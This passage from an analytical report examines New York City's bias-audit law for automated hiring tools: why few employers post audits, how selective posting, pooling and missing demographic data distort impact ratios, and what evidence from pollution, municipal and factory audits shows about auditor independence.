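Politicians have also proposed new laws. In May, Hoodline (2026) reported that a Council bill to create an AI watchdog had seven sponsors. In October, the NYC Mayor's Office announced a bill that would let New Yorkers sue companies for unfair business practices (*Mayor Mamdani to Introduce POWER Act*, 2026), but it is unclear whether a missing bias audit would count as one. The Council has already passed Local Law 25, *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools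 affect employees. The law appears to have grown out of a bill that PoliticsNY described as concerning the city's own workforce (*Bills outlining civil service protections against artificial intelligence and discrimination*, 2025). A study limited to that workforce would not show which private employers use covered tools.

### Why so few employers post audits

The law was new, but that can explain only part of the low posting rate. In late 2023, some employers were probably unaware of the law or still looking for an auditor. If these were the main reasons, posting should have become common later, but a 2025 count found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. The two samples differ, so they don't show that posting fell, but they give no sign that it rose sharply.

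The narrow scope of the law is a better explanation. It fits the 23 employers that said the law did not apply to them, and the conclusion of Groves and colleagues that most companies considered their tools exempt. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that the law also led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, even without enforcement. An employer that does not use the tools has no audit to post and is not violating the law.

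Other employers have withheld their audit results. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit. Wright and colleagues also describe an employer that removed its report before their study began. An archived copy shows impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, and it did not answer the researchers' questions. These cases do not show how common withholding is.

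Wright and colleagues argue that withholding an audit can make financial sense. An employer with no audit faces a maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. They say discrimination cases can cost much more, but the one they cite, a federal age-discrimination case against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, settled for $365,000, less than the maximum fine. A large class action could cost more, but the fines could also be higher if DCWP counted missing notices separately. For a covered employer with a bad result, the chance of being fined probably matters more than the maximum fine.

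Weak enforcement and fear of lawsuits are hard to separate. An employer may fear a lawsuit enough to hide a result only because it does not expect DCWP to notice. In an example with invented probabilities, an employer that sees a 1 percent chance of a full year's fines has an expected fine of $5,475. If publishing a bad impact ratio raises the chance of a $365,000 settlement by two percentage points, publishing has an expected cost of $7,300, so withholding is cheaper. If the chance of the fine rises to 5 percent, the expected fine is $27,375 and publishing becomes cheaper.

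The effect of legal advice is also hard to isolate, because what lawyers recommend after a bad result is mostly private. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may tell clients it is safer to withhold an audit than to publish results that could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Law firms' public advice is more cautious. DLA Piper tells covered employers to obtain a compliant audit and publish it. It also suggests a "privileged review" of existing audits, in which a company and its lawyers can look for problems and usually keep their discussions confidential.

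A rise in published audits in 2026 would not clearly distinguish between these explanations, because two changes both encourage posting. The Justice Department's opinion against disparate-impact liability should make employers less afraid of federal enforcement, and DCWP's new resources should make them more afraid of fines. Private lawsuits also remain a threat. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes pending cases against the vendors Workday and Eightfold AI.

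The existing evidence shows that some employers believe they are exempt, some have dropped the tools and some have withheld audits, but not how many are in each group. To find out, DCWP could pick employers at random from those that have posted nothing and inspect how they use their hiring software. Wright and colleagues would instead remove most of the employer's discretion by covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simplified score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. A missing audit would then be much easier to interpret.

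### How selective posting distorts the results

Published audits give a distorted picture because employers with good results are more likely to post them than employers with bad ones. A low posting rate alone would not cause this. If every employer posted its audit with the same 5 percent probability, the few published audits would still give a fair picture on average.

Call an audit "bad" if it contains at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The share of published audits that are bad depends on how many audits are bad and how often each kind of employer posts:

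bad share of published audits = (B × p) ÷ (B × p + G × q)

Here B and G are the numbers of bad and good audits, and p and q are the probabilities that employers publish a bad audit and a good one. If 40 of 100 audits are bad, and employers publish every good audit but only one in ten bad ones, the public sees 60 good audits and 4 bad ones. About 6 percent of published audits are then bad, compared with 40 percent of all audits. Selective publication produces this gap even if every published audit is correct.

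Wright and colleagues collected 386 published impact ratios, which look favourable because only nine were below 0.8. They say that 96 percent of published audit reports had ratios above that threshold, but their counts give about 98 percent, and the figure is a share of ratios rather than reports. The ratios came from 13 different reports, some of which more than one employer had posted. The nine low ratios could all be in one report or spread across as many as nine.

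This matters because Wright and colleagues contrast the favourable ratios with what auditors told them in interviews, that many and perhaps most tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. A tool can violate the rule with a single low ratio among dozens. If the nine low ratios were in nine different reports, most of the published audits would show a violation, which would fit the auditors' impression fairly well. If they were all in one report, the published audits would look much better than the auditors' description of the market, and selective posting would be one plausible reason. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove selective posting. Employers might also have measured the ratios badly, or the employers in the sample might have had better tools.

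Selective posting could also create a false trend. Employers whose ratios get worse may stop publishing, and only 13 of 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024. If the missing follow-up reports would have shown disproportionately low ratios, the average published ratio would rise without any tool becoming fairer. The average would also rise if employers abandoned their most biased tools, which would be a real improvement. An outsider who sees only the published audits could not tell which had happened.

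## What do the published audits show, and what do they leave out?

Between July 2023 and early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues assembled the fullest collection of audits under Local Law 144. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours on it. They searched employers' careers pages, job advertisements and privacy policies, ran keyword searches and compared lists with other researchers. They also searched auditors' websites, where one audit sometimes led them to several more. Some employers and auditors overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address, so the team began saving permanent copies. They had to leave out one report that disappeared from its website before they had saved it properly.

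The collection holds 44 reports containing 116 audits. A report covers one vendor's tools, as posted by one organisation in one year. An audit is the set of results for one tool and one type of job, so a report can contain several. The reports came from 31 organisations and covered 22 vendors' products. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20 percent of the reports and BABL AI another 16 percent, so three firms' working habits shape more than half of the evidence. The collection cannot represent the audits that employers paid for and kept private.

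### Why 53 percent and 2 percent can both be right

Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 percent of audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This seems to contradict *Null Compliance*, in which only nine of 386 published ratios, or about 2 percent, were that low. The two studies were counting different things:

| What the researchers counted | Share with a ratio below 0.8 | Source |
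|---|---|---|
| Single impact ratios | 2% | *Null Compliance* |
| Sets of results, such as all the comparisons by race for one tool | 23% | Gerchick and colleagues |
| Whole audits | 53% | Gerchick and colleagues |

A complete New York audit has two ratios for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations, 23 in all. If one of them is 0.75, the whole audit joins the 53 percent, while the other 22 ratios count as favourable in a tally of single ratios. Suppose each ratio independently had the 9 in 386 chance of being low. The share of audits with at least one low ratio would then be

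1 − (1 − 9/386)^23 ≈ 0.42

or 42 percent. The 13 reports in *Null Compliance* had about 30 ratios each, and at that length the share rises to 51 percent. Real ratios are not independent, because the same applicants appear in several of them. Low ratios therefore tend to occur together, and the true share would be somewhat lower. The later collection also covers another year of audits. Still, most of the apparent contradiction is arithmetic.

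The difference is easy to miss. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of Barcelona's public employment agency, reports that 96 percent of posted audits in New York had ratios above 0.8. It then cites Gerchick's collection, in which more than half of the audits had a ratio below 0.8. It also describes the 391 employers in the earlier search as covered by the law, although nobody had established that they were.

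An unbiased tool can produce low ratios by chance, so the 53 percent doesn't mean that half of the tools are biased. Suppose a tool gives every applicant an even chance of advancing, and the top group's rate is 0.5. A group of 20 applicants will have a ratio below 0.8 about 13 percent of the time. If an audit includes five groups of that size, at least one will have a ratio that low about half the time.

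The published results look at least partly like what chance would produce. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, and none came from comparing men with women, where the groups are largest. In 41 percent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had a rate less than four-fifths of a white group's. In the other 59 percent, Gerchick and colleagues saw no clear pattern in which groups did well or badly. Real racial disparities could explain the 41 percent, and chance variation in small groups could explain much of the rest, but the audits rarely give readers enough information to separate the two explanations.

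### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, or the employer never asks. DCWP's rules leave these people out of the ratios and require only that the audit report how many there were. In the collection, 83 percent of audits were missing race or sex for some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered those without.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. Let a_app be the number of applicants known to belong to a group, a_sel the number of them whom the tool selected, and x the number of applicants whose group is unknown. The group's selection rate is lowest if all x people belonged to it and the tool rejected every one of them. It is highest if they all belonged to it and the tool selected every one:

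a_sel ÷ (a_app + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (a_sel + x) ÷ (a_app + x)

Suppose a tool selected 45 of 100 applicants known to be women, and men had the highest selection rate, 0.5. The audit would report an impact ratio of 0.90. But if another 40 applicants did not state their sex, all of them could be women. The women's selection rate would then be 45 ÷ 140, or 0.32, if none of the 40 were selected, and 85 ÷ 140, or 0.61, if all of them were. Dividing these rates by the men's rate gives a possible range of 0.64 to 1.21 for the impact ratio.

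Under this method, 70 percent of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. The method makes an extreme assumption, because it counts every unknown applicant as a member of whichever group is being examined, and the same 40 people cannot be both all women and all men. The paper's appendix therefore uses a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants belong to the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. If half of the known applicants in the example are women, 20 of the 40 unknown applicants are counted as women, and the range narrows to between 0.75 and 1.08. The share of impact ratios that could be below 0.8 falls to 28 percent.

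Neither figure estimates how many tools have a ratio below 0.8. Even the 28 percent figure assumes the worst case, in which the tool rejected all the unknown members of the group. Both calculations also hold the other groups' rates fixed, although some of the unknown applicants would belong to those groups. Gerchick and colleagues prefer the first version partly because they doubt that people who withhold their race resemble those who state it. That doubt is reasonable, but it supports a wide range and doesn't show which end is more accurate.

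For small groups, leaving out people of unknown race or sex creates so much uncertainty that the reported ratio is almost uninformative. DCWP's first example leaves out 250 such people. Counting them could move the ratio for Native American or Alaska Native women from the reported 0.79 to anywhere between 0.05 and 1.84.

The law is mainly responsible for this problem. An auditor cannot make applicants state their race, and an auditor who simply reports the number of unknowns complies with the rules. But the tool scored these people, so the auditor can usually find out how many of them advanced. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits publish the selection rates of applicants who did not disclose their group, together with ranges like the ones above.

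### Groups too small to report

*Null Compliance* found that employers had omitted a fifth of the ratios under the 2 percent rule for small groups, mostly those for Indigenous groups. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, by two staff members of the audit firm Eticas, compares the rule with census figures for New York City. American Indian and Alaska Native people, Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, and people of two or more races each fall below 2 percent once men and women are counted separately. If applicants mirrored the city's population, an auditor could omit six of the 14 groups that combine race and sex.

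Eticas goes a little too far in arguing that the law systematically excludes these people, because the exclusion is optional and a reader can still work out an omitted group's ratio from the numbers that the summary must include. Eticas also wants the city to abolish the 2 percent rule, but this would reveal little about the smallest groups. Pacific Islander men are about 0.02 percent of the city's population, so 10,000 typical applicants would include about two of them. A regulator could learn more by combining several years of data for these groups, which is the only clearly useful purpose of pooling.

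### What pooling does to a ratio

Pooling means combining applicants from several employers, or for several jobs, before calculating the rates. DCWP's rules allow pooling. An employer that has already used the tool may rely on pooled data if it contributed its own records, however few. An employer that has never used the tool may rely entirely on other employers' records.

Suppose two employers use the same software, and 100 men and 100 women apply to each:

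| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Employer B | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Pooled | 100 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 0.9 |

The rules allow employer A to publish the 0.9 figure, which is accurate, even though the tool selects women who apply there at 0.6 times the rate for men.

Pooling can also create a gap that no employer has. Suppose one employer advances 80 percent of all applicants, men and women alike, and another advances 20 percent. If 100 men and 20 women apply to the first, and 20 men and 100 women apply to the second, the pooled rates are 70 percent for men and 30 percent for women. The ratio is 0.43, although each employer advanced men and women at the same rate. A pooled ratio can therefore hide a real gap or show a false one, and a vendor with a low ratio may have good reason to dispute it.

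Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data in an employer's audit came from that employer. The data may not come from New York City either. The rules do not require local data, and Eticas noticed published audits with population breakdowns that did not look like the city's. Eticas would limit audits to the last 12 months of hiring relevant to New York, but in some cases in the collection, a 2024 audit appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 audit before it.

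### A vendor that looked fair on average

Researchers need separate records to measure what pooling hides, but vendors rarely share them. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained such records from pymetrics, a vendor that assessed applicants using online games that measured traits such as risk-taking, planning and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its own database. The model scored new applicants between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation.

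The data cover 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the agreement, pymetrics had 30 days to ask for the removal of confidential information but could not veto the findings.

The pooled results look unremarkable. The tools recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants, the lowest, is 0.90 times the rate for white applicants. A similar analysis published earlier by pymetrics researchers found no difference that would invite scrutiny under US employment law.

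Bommasani and colleagues then analysed each position separately, because federal guidelines assess discrimination job by job. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group only if the group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms, so they also applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5 percent.

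| Group | Positions with adverse impact | Share of positions tested | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 47 | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 6 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 4 | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Without the correction, the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants would be 136. If Black and Asian applicants to the flagged positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward. Adverse impact by sex alone was rare, with 17 positions flagged for women and one for men. Results for Black women were much worse when sex and race were combined, with 44 percent of their applications going to positions that had adverse impact on them as a group.

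Grouping the positions by occupation hid nearly all of these disparities. The combined ratios fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, to 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. An auditor who reported one ratio for all sales jobs and another for all office jobs would have seemed thorough but missed the disparities in individual positions.

In an interview for *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the study's leaders, explained the pattern by describing a model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so that the averages balance. But only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants, so equally large gaps in the other direction did not offset the large gaps. It seems more likely that the many positions with small gaps diluted the fewer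 positions with large ones in the average.

### How far the pymetrics result reaches

Some accounts of the study misstate what it found. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary from the university's AI institute, says that 26 percent of Black applicants and 15 percent of Asian applicants applied to positions where the system discriminated against their group. In the paper, those are the shares of applications, and the shares of applicants are 31 and 19 percent. Stanford HAI also says that the tools "increase racial bias". The study did not test this, because it had no record of whom the same employers would have chosen without the software. Adverse impact is also only the first step of a legal claim, and the researchers could not tell whether the models predicted good performance or whether a fairer alternative existed.

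Dunham's headline refers to a tool that passed its audit, but the study did not examine a New York audit. Its data come from one vendor with an unusual method and end about six months before enforcement began. About 60 percent of applicants had not stated their race. The researchers expect this to make their totals too low, because they could not count affected people who had not stated their race or test positions where too few applicants had stated theirs. The totals probably are too low, but the ratio for any one position could be wrong in either direction, as the missing-data ranges show.

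The result is still serious for anyone who relies on pooled audits. The vendor tried to remove bias from each model before releasing it, and its pooled figures were well above 0.8, yet a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact. A pooled ratio can therefore look good even when particular jobs have large gaps. Nobody knows how often this happens in the audits published in New York, because the separate records are private. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62 percent of audits.

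Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors and regulators measure adverse impact for each position, and note that New York's official example appears to merge all the data. But many positions attract too few applicants for a reliable ratio, and 974 of the 1,746 positions in their data dropped out of the analysis for Black applicants. A sensible audit would report separate ratios for the large positions and pool only the rest.

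The study also found that the tools rejected 4 percent of the people who applied to ten positions from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. It applied the same test to an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large firms, and found that the number of universal rejections matched chance. The excess in the tools' rejections probably arose because pymetrics stored each person's game results for 330 days and reused them, so similar models kept producing similar results. No impact ratio can detect this pattern, and an audit of one employer cannot reveal it even if the data are divided by position.

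Averages can mislead within a single organisation too. At the Barcelona agency in *Applied and Filtered*, women made up 51.5 percent of registrants and 49.8 percent of hires, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers examined each stage and type of job, they found five disparities. The impact ratio for shortlisting was 0.76 for full-time jobs and 0.79 for mid-salary jobs. *Applied and Filtered* argues that the kind of audit New York requires would have declared the system non-discriminatory. But New York's audits measure which candidates the tool moves forward, which is closer to shortlisting than to hiring, and they don't have to reach a verdict. An auditor who separated full-time jobs from the rest would have found the gap, but the law gives auditors no reason to do so.

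### What auditors got wrong on their own

Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small share of the problems they found to auditors breaking the rules. An auditor can follow the rules and still publish a pooled ratio that is based on a minority of applicants and calculated at a cut-off no employer uses. But some auditors also made choices that the law did not require and does not excuse.

The worst flaws involve test data, meaning any data that does not come from real use of the tool. About 75 percent of the reports used historical data and 16 percent used test data. For the other 9 percent, the researchers couldn't tell. DCWP allows test data only when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, and the summary must explain how the auditor obtained it. Neither condition sets a standard for the data's quality. At least one audit used scores from a random-number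 generator. Such scores come from the same distribution for every group, so with enough invented applicants all the ratios approach 1, whatever the real tool does. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. The city could have set a standard for test data, but a competent auditor should have avoided these mistakes without one.

Auditors also calculated the ratio in different ways. The official definition divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio can exceed 1, but 54 percent of audits contained one that did. Most of these were DCI Consulting Group's audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, in which DCI's way of aggregating data sometimes produced a different comparison group. Dividing by a lower rate raises every group's ratio. If the top group's rate is 0.6 and the auditor divides by 0.5, a group with a rate of 0.42 appears to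 have a ratio of 0.84 instead of 0.70.

The top group may consist of only four people, which can be a good reason not to use it as the benchmark. One other audit seems to have chosen its benchmark only from groups above the 2 percent limit, and the rules give some support for that. The DCI audits described their method, so a careful reader could work out what they had done. But a reader who compares two auditors' ratios without noticing the difference in method will draw the wrong conclusion.

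Some audits also contained simpler mistakes, such as a published selection rate that did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. Rounding explained only some of these differences. *Null Compliance* mentions that a Holistic AI audit of the property company Lendlease gave no impact ratios for race. Missing dates are more often the employer's fault. Employers must post the date of the tool's first use, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find it for 86 percent of audits.

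Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports posted by different companies, which they call "silent duplicates". JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to share some of the same underlying analysis. Sharing an audit is lawful under DCWP's notice, which allows several employers using the same tool to rely on the same audit if they provide their historical data for it. *Null Compliance* disagrees in a footnote, which says each employer must publish a unique report because each has to contribute its own data. However, the reports did not say they were shared, so a reader could mistake four postings of one result for four separate tests. Because of this duplication, the 116 audits also contain less independent evidence than their number suggests.

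### Claims that the numbers cannot support

Companies and auditors sometimes described these statistics as proof of fairness. The vendor Sense wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of the audit did not appear to state how many applicants were in each group or how many were of unknown race or sex. On an online dashboard for the vendor Beamery, the auditor Warden AI coloured every result green, meaning "clear", although the audit used only test data. When the law took effect, some news outlets said companies would have to prove their hiring software was free of bias.

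BABL AI went further than most auditors by stating whether a tool had "passed" particular standards. It did so even when its audits of the matching model sold by Eightfold lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by the firm that recorded any failure. Clients could have kept failing audits private, so this doesn't prove the firm was lenient. But readers could learn little from a pass the firm published, since they had no published failure to compare it with.

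The law contributes to this problem by requiring statistics without setting a standard for interpreting them. Auditors have to invent a standard if they want to offer a verdict, and without a verdict, job applicants are left with a table that few of them can interpret. Gerchick and colleagues propose that auditors reach a conclusion, as financial auditors must, by following clear guidelines that are published with the audit and explain how the results lead to that conclusion.

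## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

An employer or vendor that needs a New York bias audit can pick any auditor who meets the city's loose definition of independence, negotiate a price, and switch to another auditor the next year. Evidence from other industries suggests that auditors who work on such terms are more lenient. In most of these cases, the same party both chose and paid the auditor, but a regulator can choose the auditor and still bill the audited company. Taking away the choice is usually easier than finding someone else to pay, so it matters whether the leniency comes from who chooses the auditor or who pays.

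### How a client can influence an audit

The most familiar influence on auditors is fear of losing the client. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) cites earlier research on financial audits showing that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. A large audit firm can survive the loss of one client, but the career of the partner in charge may depend on keeping it. Bias auditors may have more to fear, since the published New York audits cover only 22 vendors' products and a lost vendor may be hard to replace.

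Some auditors charge little for the first audit in the hope of more profitable work later, which is called "low-balling". Moore and colleagues cite some evidence that low-balling makes auditors more willing to go along with the client, though other studies contradict this.

Clients can also shop for a favourable result, and this works even if no auditor bends. Suppose a hiring tool is a close case, and each of three honest auditors has a 30 percent chance of choosing data and methods that put every impact ratio above 0.8. A client that hires one auditor has a 30 percent chance of a favourable report. If the auditors' choices are independent, a client that keeps hiring until it gets a favourable report, and tries up to three auditors, succeeds with a probability of

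1 − 0.7^3 ≈ 0.66

or 66 percent. Outsiders need never learn about the unfavourable ones. If some auditors have a reputation for leniency, the client can save money by going to them first.

The contract is a third influence. The client can limit the work to the city's minimum calculations on pooled records, and even an honest auditor then answers only the question the client chose. Developers of the most advanced AI have similar power over their outside testers. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, these evaluations nearly always take place under confidential contracts that the two sides negotiate case by case, and outsiders rarely see the terms on scope, access or publication.

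### Moral seduction

Moore and colleagues think that deliberate corruption is the exception and that unconscious bias is far more common. In what they call "moral seduction", pressures to favour the client build up gradually while the auditor continues to feel objective.

One reason is that people with a stake in a conclusion look harder for flaws in the evidence against it. For example, a bias auditor might first calculate an impact ratio of 0.78. She knows the client hopes for 0.8, so she checks the file again, finds 40 duplicate applications, removes them and gets 0.81. The correction is right, but if she had first calculated 0.82, she probably would not have looked for duplicates, although removing them might have lowered the ratio to 0.78. Over many audits, her results will favour her clients, even if she can defend every correction she makes.

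Auditors also mostly judge other people's work. Moore and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more willing to approve a biased proposal from someone else than to make one themselves. A bias auditor is in that position when a vendor proposes which records to use and asks her to confirm they are suitable.

Small concessions can then grow. Moore and colleagues imagine a financial auditor who lets a borderline practice pass in the first year. In the second year he overlooks something slightly worse, because objecting would cast doubt on his earlier decision. In the third he approves a clear violation, and by the fourth he and the client are hiding it together. The researchers offer this as a partial explanation of how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came to approve the books of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Their explanation is a hypothesis, but yearly bias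 audits by the same firm would create the same temptation.

In experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, affiliation with an interested party influenced people's private judgements as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The participants seem to have believed their own biased assessments, which suggests that stronger rewards for honesty might not be enough to stop auditors from favouring their clients.

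Individual cases can neither confirm nor refute the theory that auditors are unconsciously biased. In 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, held hearings on auditors who also sold consulting. Its commissioners wanted an email or memo that showed corrupt intent, and industry lobbyists replied that there was no evidence of a single tainted audit. But neither an unconsciously biased audit nor an honest one would leave such a memo. Only a comparison of many audits under different arrangements can test the theory, and in 2006 Moore and colleagues acknowledged that they had only indirect evidence on whether clients' power to hire and fire auditors made audits worse.

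### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best direct evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its more polluting plants have had to hire outside auditors every year. The auditors visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the plant and the state regulator. The system had formal safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, had to renew its certification every two years, and could lose it for false reporting. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the required measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Evidently, at least some auditors were reporting readings they had not taken.

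Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the terms. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random for a two-year reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
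- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

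The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of these plants, so auditors' reports under each system could be compared with independent measurements.

| Terms | Auditors' readings within the legal limit | Rechecks within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| Reformed system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

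Under the usual terms, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal. The reform cut these false reports by about 80 percent.

Honest mistakes do not easily explain the pattern of the auditors' readings. For fine particles from boiler chimneys, 73 percent of their readings under the old system fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Only 19 percent of the rechecks fell in that range, and 59 percent were over the limit. Auditors seem to have preferred numbers low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention. Under the reform, 39 percent of auditors' readings still fell in this range, compared with 14 percent of rechecks, so some false reporting continued.

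The reformed plants responded by polluting less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. The drop came from water pollution, with no significant change in air pollution. It occurred mostly at the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The size of the effect depends on a few control plants with extreme readings. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

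The dirtiest plants had the most to lose from accurate reports. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70 percent of the time when its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, compared with less than 10 percent of the time when readings were under one and a half times the limit. New York has no equivalent penalty for a low impact ratio. More accurate bias audits there would give the public better information, but they might not change the tools as much as more accurate pollution audits changed the plants.

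### What the experiment can and cannot separate

Every plant in the reformed group received all the reforms together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. In particular, it does not show that auditors filed false reports because the plants paid them. Frequent rechecks with real penalties might have achieved much of the improvement even if the plants had kept paying their auditors.

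The experiment rules out the explanation that the reform simply attracted better auditors. Nine firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm reported readings as legal 18 percentage points less often at plants in the reformed group than at other plants. Auditors are also unlikely to have become more honest just because they had more money, since they had the same money when they visited the other plants.

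There is weaker evidence on two of the four parts, the accuracy bonuses and the surprise rechecks. When the bonuses began in the second year, reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump elsewhere. The researchers did not randomise the bonuses, so something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also seemed to report more accurately at ordinary plants after a surprise recheck, which suggests that rechecks can work even when the client still chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues regard that result as tentative.

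They also give reasons to think the parts depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the rechecks. If the fee were too low to cover the work, a randomly assigned auditor would still cut corners. If nobody rechecked the readings, an auditor could accept both a higher fee and a bribe. This reasoning is persuasive, but the experiment did not test it.

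Gujarat later kept the random assignment of auditors but dropped central payment. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, describes software that has assigned auditors across the state since 2015, while plants pay a fixed cost. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new guidelines require someone to double-check the auditors' work. The regulator evidently thought a company could safely pay for an audit if it controlled neither the price nor the choice of auditor. J-PAL gives results only for the trial, so it is unclear whether the statewide version works as well.

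### Town halls, factories and credit ratings

Italy provides separate evidence on who chooses the auditor. Its mayors used to pick the professional auditors who reviewed their towns' budgets. A 2011 law replaced this with a random draw, which took effect in each town when its auditor's term expired, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compares towns that had switched with towns that had not yet done so. After the switch, debt repayments rose by 9 percent and net budget surpluses by 8 percent, mostly because towns collected more property tax.

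The old system had produced close ties between auditors and the towns they audited. Before the reform, 31 percent of auditors lived in the town and 57 percent received a second term. Both shares fell to about 1 percent. The improvement was larger in towns whose last auditor had been in a first term and so could still hope for reappointment. This is what one would expect if auditors had been trying to please the mayor, although Vannutelli calls the evidence suggestive.

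The Italian result also weakens the common argument that clients should choose their auditors because they will pick ones who know their business. The new auditors had no experience of the town they audited, and in small towns most of the improvement came from auditors who were completely new to municipal auditing. But Italy's auditors advise on budgets as well as checking them, and Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the audits. A bias auditor who does not understand a vendor's software may also be at a greater disadvantage than an accountant in an unfamiliar town.

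Studies of factory inspections come closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Buyers such as large clothing and electronics brands may send auditors to check conditions at their suppliers, and sometimes the supplier pays. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 such audits at almost 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when one of them had been to the factory before, or when the team had less experience or training.

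Nobody assigned the payer at random, so factories whose suppliers paid may have differed in other ways. The study also had no rechecks to show which auditors were right. A buyer that wants to look tough or negotiate a lower price might prefer a long list of violations. The study is therefore good evidence that audit findings vary with who pays, but weaker evidence that auditors paid by suppliers miss real problems.

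Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, have a similar conflict because the borrower usually pays for the rating. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that could not get the top rating from one agency could try another. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, use this history to argue that AI developers should not choose their own evaluators. The analogy is fair, but the crisis had many causes, so investors' losses do not measure how much the payment model distorted ratings.

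### What can keep a paid auditor honest

Investors may still rely on financial auditors, whom the audited companies pay, partly because auditors have reputations to protect. An audit is worth buying only if outsiders believe it, so an auditor known for approving everything should eventually lose its clients. Even in Gujarat's old system, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Some clients evidently want an accurate report, perhaps to find problems before a regulator does.

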